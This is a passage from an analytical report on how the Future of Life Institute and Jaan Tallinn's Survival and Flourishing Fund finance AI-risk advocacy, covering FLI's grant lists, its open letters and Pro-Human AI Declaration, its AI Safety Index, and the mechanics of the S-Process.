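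FLI required applicants to identify their own moral "red lines" for AI, but it singled out uncontrollable systems as something to avoid and wanted projects to support AI as a tool under human control. Recipients may use the money to campaign against superintelligence in sermons, podcasts or declarations, but not to lobby or support candidates. The winning projects mostly offer conferences, media work, joint statements and training for clergy.

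**Film and online media.** FLI supports the film and television developer HITRECORD in producing digital content about the risks and opportunities of AI. It also lists $250,000 for the AI Narrative Project, which encourages storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media. Individual creators can apply to FLI's Digital Media Accelerator. According to Granted AI, the accelerator supports YouTube series, TikTok channels, newsletters and podcasts about subjects such as human extinction and the loss of control over AI, and is aimed at people who already have an audience. FLI's *Our work* also describes a contest for creative work about superintelligence, with five prizes of $10,000.

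FLI may not count payments to creators, such as a YouTuber or a film company, as grants in its accounts. It could instead include them in the $2.0 million for contracts and awards.

**Journalism.** Tarbell pays established journalists to report on AI, including the inner workings of AI companies and their lobbying. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, received $487,000 for "Unmasking AI", a project that examines dealings between large technology companies and governments, as well as wider risks from AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026), FLI has no editorial control over the reporting. But the stated goals include "influencing policy and regulatory changes in AI", so it is difficult to say whether the grant funds journalism or advocacy. Readers may find independent reporting persuasive because FLI does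 not write it.

**Experts and policymakers.** The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the largest outside recipient on the two lists. It promotes research on safe AI, tries to shape policy and brings specialists together. It received two grants for general support. The first, $1.5 million, is among the tax-return grants listed by Kindora, and the second, $1.95 million, is in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, received $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and nuclear weapons, biological risks, military autonomy and cybersecurity. Its *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) gives the full sum, but FLI's tax return for that year includes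 only half of it.

CARMA researches ways to lower the risks of advanced AI and advocates for its findings. The Talos Fellowship employs people starting careers in European AI policy. Its $129,000 grant is the smallest known amount on the 2025 list. The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, received support for a project on "long-view leadership", and the University of Virginia received support for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of advanced AI. The Foresight Institute's $485,000 grant funds hopeful visions of the future, which are only loosely connected to AI risk.

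FLI spends much less on outreach to young people, conservatives and religious believers than on supporting experts. Encode, the Institute for Family Studies and the Faith Matters Foundation received a total of $974,000, compared with about $5.1 million for IASEAI, the Federation of American Scientists and Talos. Including the two public calls narrows the gap, but expert bodies still receive the largest single grants.

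### The Improve the News Foundation

The Improve the News Foundation, which runs a news aggregator, is one of FLI's largest recipients but appears on neither list. It received $6.2 million in FLI grants in 2021 and 2022. Kindora lists a third grant, for $2.1 million, which is consistent with the 2023 return. The three grants total $8.3 million, more than twice what IASEAI received in 2024 and 2025. The foundation is not among the ten largest recipients that Grantable extracts from the 2024 return, so the grants seem to have stopped or become much smaller.

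Max Tegmark, FLI's president, is known as the founder of Improve the News. In its grant entries, FLI labels the Lightcone Foundation and the Future of Life Foundation as related organisations, but it does not mention Tegmark's connection to Improve the News. It describes the grants to Improve the News only as support for better "truth-finding tools" and a better "informational ecosystem".

Other parts of FLI's returns leave the relationship unclear. In ProPublica's summaries, only the 2022 return has a note about conflict-of-interest transactions, although Improve the News received money in the years before and after. The note could concern something else, such as FLI's payments to directors that year. Tegmark received $409,755 in 2023 and $457,840 in 2024 from a related organisation that the summaries do not name. The summaries do not connect that pay with Improve the News, and it could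 have come from another organisation, such as the Beneficial AI Foundation.

Counting the $8.3 million in grants as AI risk advocacy would greatly exaggerate FLI's early spending on advocacy. Tools for comparing news coverage might help people think about AI, but they do not promote a view about its dangers.

### How much of the 2025 total the lists explain

Six of the eight institutional grants for 2025 have known amounts, which total $3.8 million. Five more grants may belong to that year: those to PauseAI US, the Institute for Security and Technology and the AI Narrative Project, plus $350,000 for the Peace Research and Education Program and $80,300 for Formation Research. Together with the first six, they total $4.9 million, or 18% of the $26.7 million in FLI's accounts.

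Even if FLI spent the full budgets of its calls on public engagement ($5 million) and concentrated power ($4 million) in 2025, and paid the second half of the Federation of American Scientists' grant that year, these and the six institutional grants would come to $13.5 million. About $13.2 million, half the total, would remain unaccounted for. Grants to CARMA and HITRECORD explain some of that, but they would have to average $6.6 million, more than three times IASEAI's grant, to explain all of it. The religious projects do not reduce the gap because FLI planned to choose them in May 2026.

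This count is probably too high. FLI began reviewing applications for the call on concentrated power in 2024, so it may have paid some of those grants before 2025. FLI also reserves the right to pay winners from donor-advised funds. If it put the money into those funds in an earlier year, the payments would not appear as 2025 grants.

The gap is more likely to consist of grants to outside groups that FLI did not highlight, including some abroad, than of transfers within FLI's own network. Such transfers could still account for part of it, as they did in 2022 and 2023, but the 2025 accounts make a large one less likely. Auditors expect a charity to disclose significant dealings with related organisations, and FLI reports no grants to them, although it reports sums as small as $2,883 that they owed it.

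Tax returns can fill much of the gap in FLI's grant lists. Thirteen grants in Kindora's list, totaling $6.3 million, are consistent with FLI's 2024 return and make up about three quarters of what FLI gave that year. One of them, $2.5 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, was for Encode, Tarbell, The Elders and two other purposes. ProPublica's latest return for FLI covers 2024, so the same check is not yet possible for 2025.

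### The share that goes to advocacy

A narrow definition of advocacy covers grants whose main purpose is to persuade or organise the public or a large group within it. It includes PauseAI US, the Institute for Family Studies, Faith Matters, the AI Narrative Project and the teaching materials for religious communities. A wide definition adds IASEAI, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Talos, which try to influence policy through expertise, journalism or training. Foresight, Formation Research and the Peace Research and Education Program fit neither definition.

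The result depends heavily on the public engagement call, because most of its winners have no individual amount in the first column below. The second column adds the call's full $5 million to the six institutional grants, with 13 of the 14 projects counted as public campaigning and the military dialogue as policy work.

| Definition | The 11 grants with known amounts ($4.9 million) | Six institutional grants plus the full call ($8.8 million) |
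|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $1.4 million (29%) | $5.4 million (61%) |
| Wide | $4.0 million (81%) | $8.3 million (94%) |

Most of the grants that FLI makes public are therefore advocacy in the wide sense, and between 30% and 60% of the money in them is for public campaigning. Identified advocacy makes up 5% to 20% of the full $26.7 million under the narrow definition and 15% to 31% under the wide one. These shares are minimums because some of the unexplained money surely paid for advocacy too.

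The percentages in the table may not hold for the whole total, because FLI chose which institutional grants to highlight, and in earlier years its largest grants had little to do with public campaigning. Still, support for work that meets the narrow definition fairly clearly grew from 2024 to 2025. Of the $6.3 million itemised for 2024, only about $285,000, or 5%, clearly meets that definition: Encode's grant, $25,000 to Future Coalition and a $10,000 contest prize. A little of the money for The Elders might also qualify, but not enough to match even the lower estimate for 2025.

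### Pause groups missing from the lists

PauseAI US is the only well-known pause group among the named recipients. PauseAI Global, a separate organisation, is not among the institutional grantees of 2024 and 2025 or the recipients in the available tax returns. Control AI is also absent, though it has campaigned alongside FLI. Stop AI, a protest group that has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, is absent too, and FLI's rule that grantees must act lawfully could be enough to exclude it.

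The absence of PauseAI Global and Control AI from the lists is only weak evidence that FLI has not funded them. Both are based in Europe, so FLI would not have to name them on its public return. Either could be the winner of the grant for a scaling moratorium, though that could also be a group with a similar aim. FLI could also have hired either group as a contractor, and that payment would not be a grant.

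Publication delays add to the uncertainty. FLI planned to choose the winners of its public engagement call in June 2025, but its page on the PauseAI US grant dates from May 2026. Its list of 2025 institutional grants dates from July 2026, so a pause group that received an institutional grant in 2026 might not be listed until mid-2027.

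## Campaign records: what the Future of Life Institute runs itself

Besides paying other groups to campaign, FLI writes open letters, buys advertising, holds conferences and grades AI companies on safety. In 2023 its central demand was that companies stop training larger models for six months. It now wants a ban on superintelligence with no end date. Since early 2026 it has presented that ban as part of a broader "pro-human" programme, which also covers children, jobs, faith and the power of technology companies.

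### The six-month pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety rules. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused.

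More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI. Two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, also signed. FLI's accounts do not show what the letter cost, but publishing a letter online takes mostly staff time.

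The signatories had different views of the risks and of the pause. Musk feared that AI could threaten human existence, whereas the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more worried about AI-generated propaganda. Mostaque signed although he doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper cited in the letter, objected that FLI was neglecting harms that AI was already causing.

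The letter named a model, a period and the people who should act, so anyone could check whether it had worked. It did not work, as Musk had predicted when he signed it. Companies went on to train far more powerful models, and no government imposed a moratorium.

FLI also campaigned for particular laws. In 2024 it bought a full-page advertisement urging California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. In the advertisement's few lines, FLI recommended the bill as good for both innovation and safety (Future of Life Institute, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill. Because FLI used the advertisement to ask for action on a named bill, its cost probably counted towards FLI's lobbying limit.

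### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 FLI published a much shorter text. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post by plex (2025) from the day of the launch, reproduces the full wording. A note above the text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

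This halt is longer but narrower than the one FLI wanted in 2023. A company could comply and still train models well beyond GPT-4, as long as it was not trying to build superintelligence. The line would be hard to draw, because developers cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do. The statement also leaves open who would impose the ban and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or that the public had agreed. This lets supporters sign without settling these questions, and makes it hard for opponents to name a date on which the demand failed.

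The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, had organised its own one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. According to its AI Safety Newsletter, that statement was meant to establish that experts took the risk seriously, while FLI's pause letter asked for a specific policy on a set timetable. The newsletter argues that the 2025 statement does some of both, because it calls for action and a wide range of people support it.

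The first signatories included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. FLI had few such signatories from the American right in 2023.

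The statement gathered almost half of its signatures within about ten days of its launch. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 in its newsletter at the end of October. A later version of the statement's website shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition run by Ekō, an online campaigning organisation. The protest group PauseAI puts the total at more than 110,000. The highest count, 134,015, appears on a list of open letters kept by the Future of Life Institute and dates from late March 2026 or later.

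### The New Orleans meeting

FLI began its 2026 campaign in private. About 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing beforehand who else FLI had invited, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for the news site The Verge. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, probably by mistake. The event's own page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (FLI, 2026), and the copy of the declaration on FLI's main website both give the dates as 26 to 28 January.

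Max Tegmark invited many of the participants himself. FLI had already tried out the idea at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. FLI left out the AI industry because Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, had seen companies dominate similar events through their size and money. Nine years earlier, in 2017, FLI had included the industry in its conference at Asilomar in California. That conference produced 23 principles for AI research, whose endorsers included Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

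Nguyen says the list of participants remains private, but FLI's page for the event names about 100 people. Twelve work for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, which seems to have helped run the meeting. That leaves about 80 others, which is close to Nguyen's figure, though some may not have attended. This group includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (a body linked to the largest US union federation), the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank) and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

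Many of the others were already close to FLI's cause. At least ten of the organisations represented are FLI grantees, including Encode, PauseAI US, HITRECORD, Faith Matters and the Federation of American Scientists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety sent several people between them. Conservatives seem to have been a small minority. The clearest examples are two researchers from Heritage, the editor of the journal *American Affairs*, and Joe Allen, a technology writer who used to report for Bannon's show.

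Allen told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Even the least popular principle was approved by 94% of those present. But FLI had chosen the guests and held drafting workshops beforehand, so this near-unanimity is weak evidence of how people who weren't there would react.

### "Protect What's Human"

FLI began advertising before the declaration came out, launching "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina on 9 February 2026. It planned to spend six or seven figures in each state initially and "could spend up to $8 million" overall, according to the press release *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). FLI says it wanted to reach people outside Washington and Silicon Valley while several of the states were considering AI laws. All five states had a US Senate election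 in November.

The $8 million was a ceiling, though later reports often treat it as money spent. *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’*, an article on the local news site Cardinal & Pine, gives the only figure available for a single state, $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina. Spending the same amount in each of the five states would total $6 million, which would still exceed FLI's entire media and outreach spending for 2025.

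The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters, children on bicycles and parents talking to their children. The narrator says that Americans have always had tools, but tools never replaced the people who held them. He adds that a machine cannot "teach a son right from wrong". The passages that FLI and Cardinal & Pine quote contain nothing about superintelligence or extinction.

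Anthony Aguirre, now FLI's chief executive, is more direct in interviews. He told Cardinal & Pine that there is "a matter of a year or two to get a handle on things", and that only the government can still change course. At minimum, he wants outside testing of AI systems before release, as happens with medicines. The advertisements, then, use familiar worries about work and family to build support for regulation that FLI wants partly for other reasons. FLI may well be sincere about both concerns, but responding to "Hands" does not mean endorsing its view of superintelligence.

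Child safety has also given FLI a chance to work with a Republican state government. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners).

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI released the declaration on 4 March 2026. It contains 33 principles under five headings, which cover human control of AI, concentrated power, relationships and childhood, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies. FLI wrote the preamble, and the principles came out of several workshops. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend the meeting in New Orleans but helped with the drafting.

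Some principles could be written into law with little change. AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work must carry a label. Companies must test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thinking before releasing them. Executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm or if they break a ban on products aimed at children. AI systems must not receive legal personhood. Other principles are much vaguer, such as the one that AI must not "curtail individual liberty".

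The third principle contains the ban on superintelligence, and a comparison with FLI's earlier texts shows how its demands have developed:

| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement | March 2026 declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence |
| Until when | At least six months | Scientists agree that it "will be done" safely, and the public agrees | Scientists agree that it "can be done" safely, and the public agrees |
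| Who should act | AI developers, or governments if they refuse | Not specified | Not specified |
| Other demands | Shared safety rules and outside oversight | None | 32 further principles |

The change from "will" to "can" weakens the first condition. Scientists might agree that a careful developer can build superintelligence safely and still doubt that the companies racing to build it will do so. Under the 2026 wording, their agreement that it can be done safely would be enough to meet the condition, though FLI may not have intended this.

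Another principle, "No Reckless Architectures", may restrict companies more in the near term, because a developer could break it long before building superintelligence. It rules out systems designed to copy themselves, resist shutdown or "autonomously self-improve". The declaration also requires independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control. This requirement is closer to the spirit of the 2023 letter than the ban is.

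The language has changed even more than the demands. In 2023 FLI wrote of "digital minds" that not even their creators could understand or control. The note above the 2025 statement lists "potential human extinction" among the dangers. The declaration does not contain the word "extinction". The dangers described in its preamble include a "race to replace" people as workers, carers and companions, and damage to childhood, family, faith and community.

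Of all FLI's texts, this one has the widest political support, as the endorsements listed in Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, and in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) show:

| Constituency | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Randi Weingarten |
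| Religious groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association, Faith Matters | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals |
| The right | Institute for Family Studies, Humans First | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ryan Anderson of the Ethics and Public Policy Center |
| The left | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen | Ralph Nader, Alan Minsky |
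| Parents and children's advocates | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative | Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot |
| AI safety and pause groups | Control AI, PauseAI, Encode | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |

The unions are the most significant addition, because they have members, money and lobbying experience. The religious support is weaker than it appears. Kim signed, for example, but his association is not on the list of organisations. The Heritage Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union sent people to New Orleans but are not on the list either. The Institute for Family Studies, which FLI names first among the supporting organisations, received the $550,000 grant described in the previous section. It had its own reasons to support the text, and nothing suggests that FLI paid for its signature, but its endorsement is weaker evidence of independent support than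 the teachers' union's.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which now lists 908 individuals and 313 organisations as signatories, has some support from industry. One of the four people it features at the top is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's work on AI.

### The Assembly and the Coalition

On 15 September 2026 FLI brought its allies together publicly at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. *Hit the brakes* (Stan 2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that several hundred people attended. The main speakers were Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, a leading figure on the American left. *Scoop* (Curi 2026) reported the day before the event that the programme also featured Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher.

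Sanders and Bannon both attacked the power of the AI companies and demanded tougher rules, but they disagreed about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and stop all sales of American chips to China. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, concluded that speakers largely agreed on the need for safeguards but not on what they should be.

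This disagreement matters a great deal for a ban on superintelligence, because if only American companies stopped, a Chinese company could still build it. Sanders's treaty would address that directly, but it requires cooperating with the government Bannon wants to isolate. A chip embargo could slow Chinese developers, but it would also make Beijing less willing to sign any agreement. The declaration doesn't mention China, which is probably one reason both men could support the campaign.

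They also disagreed about who should act. Bannon said that Congress would take too long and called for executive action, while Sanders was about to introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that Tegmark made a different proposal a few days later, an "FDA for AI". The FDA, the US medicines regulator, lets companies sell a drug once they have shown that it is safe and works. Tegmark's proposal fits Aguirre's call for testing before release and can coexist with a ban on superintelligence, but on its own it is a system for allowing products on to the market.

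Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. FLI's event may have persuaded her, but politicians were already moving in this direction. Sanders and Casar had announced their bill at the start of September, and Sanders had held a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI the week before.

FLI shares control of the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Aguirre is one of its five co-founders, together with Frank McCourt, the billionaire founder of the technology group Project Liberty; Tomicah Tillemann, who runs the coalition; Lara Galinsky; and Max Henderson. FLI sits on the steering committee with Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic organisation), the Canadian research institute Mila and the firm Ergo Impact. The coalition says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including the Atlantic Council and Aspen Digital. FLI's contribution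 to the coalition's budget is unknown.

The coalition's membership and aims resemble those of a policy network more than those of a protest movement. It plans to coordinate work on legislation, cooperate with countries other than the US and China, create demand for better AI products and design a "pro-human AI stack", an alternative set of open and safe AI systems. It also wants to develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action". FLI did not call for building AI systems in 2023. Partners with an interest in technology, such as Project Liberty, make the coalition richer and better connected, but they may also make it less likely to push for a ban.

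### Signature counts and press releases

The declaration's 908 individual signatories are only a small part of the campaign's support. FLI's allies also asked Ekō, which has 23 million members worldwide and whose director was on the New Orleans list, to collect signatures from the general public. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tells members that the organisers want "the largest public campaign on AI in history", and Ekō has run the same appeal on a second site, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026). By September more than a million people had signed. Scripps News put the number in the millions in its headline, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026).

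Those million people signed a form on Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) in support of the five headings, such as "Keep Humans in Charge". The form links to the full declaration, but they did not sign that text. The headings don't mention superintelligence, so it would be wrong to count these people as supporters of a ban. The 134,015 signatures on the 2025 statement are much better evidence of support for a ban.

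Ekō's appeal is also more partisan in tone than the declaration. Ekō attacks billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" who it says treat the world as a laboratory. Musk gave FLI its first large donation and signed its 2023 letter. The wording may work well with Ekō's members but would probably appeal less to many of Bannon's listeners.

For signatures it collects itself, FLI verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a team review the names. Even so, at least a dozen organisations appear twice on the list published with the declaration, which also includes a secondary school in Norway, a law firm in Beijing and someone who gave their organisation as "Self". Signatures collected through Ekō may get less scrutiny, as the forum user plex suspected of the 2025 statement.

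A more basic problem is that a signature can mean very different things. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a separate statement that "supports the spirit" of the principles, repeats the five headings and adds eight demands of its own on matters such as collective bargaining and copyright. The statement does not mention superintelligence. Project Liberty's institute signed with reservations about the provisions on liability and competition. Nguyen's article at first listed the AFL-CIO itself because FLI had supplied incorrect information, and The Verge later corrected it. The Tech Institute is a much smaller body than the federation, which represents millions of workers.

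FLI's press releases need similar care. In the March release, Hardin says the most popular principle in FLI's poll had 83% support, but FLI's full report on the poll lists one principle at 85%. Hardin also changed "could spend up to $8 million" to "will spend up to $8 million" within a month. These are small errors, but other people repeat such figures without checking.

The named signatures are good evidence that prominent people on both sides are willing to be associated with FLI's demands, because when Weingarten or Beck signs, their followers and opponents can hold them to it. The mass totals are much weaker evidence. People who sign online petitions are self-selected, often live outside the country whose laws the campaign is meant to change, and may never think about the subject again. The totals also only go up, because hardly anyone withdraws a signature. They can show that FLI and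 Ekō reached a large audience, but not whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. The signatures also give both organisations email addresses for later appeals.

### The AI Safety Index

FLI puts direct pressure on companies through its AI Safety Index, which it has published since December 2024. Its current projects include an edition for summer 2026. FLI's researchers collect evidence about each company from public documents and a voluntary questionnaire. They sort the evidence into indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models or protects whistleblowers. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F in several areas, which in 2025 were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. FLI converts the letters to numbers and averages them into an overall grade.

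No company scored above a C+ overall in the December 2025 edition. The panel gave its lowest grades, none above a D, for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. FLI's main conclusion was that the companies' safety practices fell short of their own public commitments.

These grades are useful to a campaign because journalists can report them without explaining the technical details, and legislators can cite them as evidence that voluntary safety measures are not enough. A ranking also gives companies a reason to improve, since none wants to come below its rivals. The questionnaire adds pressure because a company that refuses to answer may lose marks for secrecy. According to a summary linked from Hardin's February release, five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time in December 2025. That is a concrete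 change in company behaviour, although filling in a form takes little effort and the companies may have had other reasons for doing it.

The grades mostly measure what companies disclose and promise, so a careful but secretive company could score lower than one with good documents and poor internal practice. FLI also chooses the indicators and the experts while campaigning for laws that low grades help to justify. Past reviewers include Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley has received FLI money, and David Krueger, who runs a group opposed to the race for superintelligence. Both signed the declaration. They are well qualified, and readers can check many of their judgements against the published evidence. But a strict grade for existential safety partly reflects a view they share with FLI, that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. A reader who thinks the problem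 is easier would grade the same evidence more generously.

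## Grant lists of the Survival and Flourishing Fund: how Tallinn's money is divided and who receives it

Tallinn lets other people choose most of his grantees, whereas FLI chooses its own and runs its own campaigns. In 2025, evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants from his fortune. Between 11% and 27% of that was for AI risk advocacy, depending on which groups count as advocates. By the broader count, the share fell from 27% to about 8% in 2026, although that year's round included $1.5 million for the protest group PauseAI Global.

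### How the S-Process works

Andrew Critch, Tallinn, Oliver Habryka (who runs Lightcone Infrastructure) and two colleagues developed the S-Process (the "S" stands for "simulation"), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to divide money among applicants. In each round the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, and work with them over a series of meetings, according to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

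SFF accepts applications all year through a single form, which doubles as a request for a speculation grant. This is a fast payment that also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. Recommenders can add other applications but rarely do. According to SFF's guidance for 2026, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. That figure leaves out applicants who never reached the Recommenders, so it is not an acceptance rate.

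Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant. For each applicant they want to support, they draw a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good each further dollar would do. The curves usually slope downwards, since a group's first $50,000 might keep it open while its tenth $50,000 might pay for a nicer office. The Recommenders discuss the applicants and can revise their curves until the end of the last meeting.

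Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar. The software combines his curves with the Recommenders' and simulates many ways of delegating the money. Tallinn can then change individual amounts, and he has the final say on every grant.

SFF's announcements do not give the order in which the software spends the simulated money. In a simple version, the Recommenders take turns giving a small sum to whichever applicant they now value most, given what it has already received from anyone.

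Suppose two Recommenders, Anna and Ben, have $300,000 to divide among a policy institute, a research lab and a protest group. They value successive steps of $50,000 as follows:

| Recommender and applicant | First $50,000 | Second $50,000 | Third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: policy institute | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Anna: research lab | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Anna: protest group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: policy institute | 4 | 4 | 3 |
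| Ben: research lab | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben: protest group | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Tallinn puts a value of 10 on letting Anna direct $100,000, 8 on a second $100,000 and 4 on a third. For Ben, his values are 7, 3 and 1. The three highest values are 10, 8 and 7, so Anna directs $200,000 and Ben directs $100,000. Anna therefore takes two turns for every one that Ben takes.

| Turn | Recommender | Gives $50,000 to | Value to that Recommender |
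|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Policy institute | 10 |
| 2 | Anna | Research lab | 9 |
| 3 | Ben | Protest group | 6 |
| 4 | Anna | Policy institute | 8 |
| 5 | Anna | Research lab | 7 |
| 6 | Ben | Protest group | 5 |

All three applicants end up with $100,000. Tallinn might then move $20,000 from the protest group to the lab, or leave the result alone.

Averaging the two Recommenders' curves would have given the institute and the lab $150,000 each and the protest group nothing. The protest group's first $50,000 has an average value of 3, which is lower than the 3.5 average for even the lab's third step.

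SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. This helps groups with disputed tactics, but only if Tallinn trusts their supporter on the panel enough. The design also gives Recommenders a reason not to fund a project they expect another Recommender to fund. Even if Ben had liked the policy institute best, he could have left it to Anna and spent his share elsewhere.

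Since 2024 SFF has softened this feature a little by adding a simulated Recommender, the "Synthetic Mean", whose curves are the average of everyone's.

### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too long for some applicants. Speculation grants are faster, usually arriving within a month of approval. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve them, called Speculators, who can remain anonymous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an early Speculator, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute "in any way I see fit".

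SFF deducts the speculation grant from the amount the Recommenders later propose. If the speculation grant is larger, the recipient keeps all of it. In 2025, the Secure AI Project, which works on laws for AI developers, had already received approval for a $520,000 speculation grant when the Recommenders settled on $383,000, so it keeps the $520,000. Such excesses added $0.59 million to that year's round.

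Speculators therefore influence the results well before the Recommenders meet. An advocacy group that none of them likes will probably never get an evaluation.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only as the recipient raises money from others. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) complained that SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested" and said he wanted applicants to raise money more widely.

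Applicants can request a matching pledge, setting the matching rate, the deadline and the amount they want first as an ordinary grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that wants $35,000 without conditions and hopes to raise $50,000 from other donors, with the fund adding $2 for every $1 raised. Its pledge is therefore capped at $100,000. If the round awards the institute $100,000, it gets $35,000 outright and a $65,000 pledge. If the round awards $250,000, it gets $150,000 outright and the full $100,000 pledge.

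Asking for a pledge also improves an applicant's chances. The software first works out what each applicant would get without matching. It then calculates the combined value of that money and the outside donations needed to claim it, allowing for the chance that the applicant falls short. The applicant's multiplier is the ratio of this combined value to the value of the money alone. For example, a lab might get $100,000 without matching, and the Recommenders might think that another $100,000 from other donors would do half as much good. If the lab is sure to claim a one-to-one pledge in full, its multiplier is 1.5. The software then raises every value on the lab's curve by half and divides the money again.

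A lower matching rate gives an organisation a bigger boost but makes the money harder to claim. In 2025 four organisations, including Lightcone Infrastructure and the Centre for the Governance of AI, chose the lowest rate, 25 cents for each outside dollar. Together they would have to raise about $9.1 million to collect $2.3 million from Tallinn. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of three dollars for each outside dollar, so it needs to raise $90,000 to collect $270,000.

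The multiplier probably exaggerates how much new money the pledges attract. Donations count even if the donor has never heard of the pledge, or had promised the money before SFF announced it. Gifts from big foundations also count, though money from Tallinn or organisations he funds does not. A well-connected group can therefore claim a pledge with donations it would have received anyway.

### The Initiative Committee

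Some of Tallinn's grants involve no application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* describes discussions among Tallinn, the SFF advisers Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters. The committee approaches groups it wants to fund and sometimes also proposes the project.

It made 28 grants worth $16.6 million in 2024, not far below the $19.86 million from that year's main S-Process round, which involved twelve Recommenders and a long evaluation. The largest grant, $4 million, went to Mila, now one of FLI's partners in the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The Signal Foundation, which develops the encrypted messaging app, received $1 million.

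At least $2.5 million was for advocacy or persuasion:

- $1.2 million, in two grants, for an AI safety project at HITRECORD, which FLI also supports
- $1 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety
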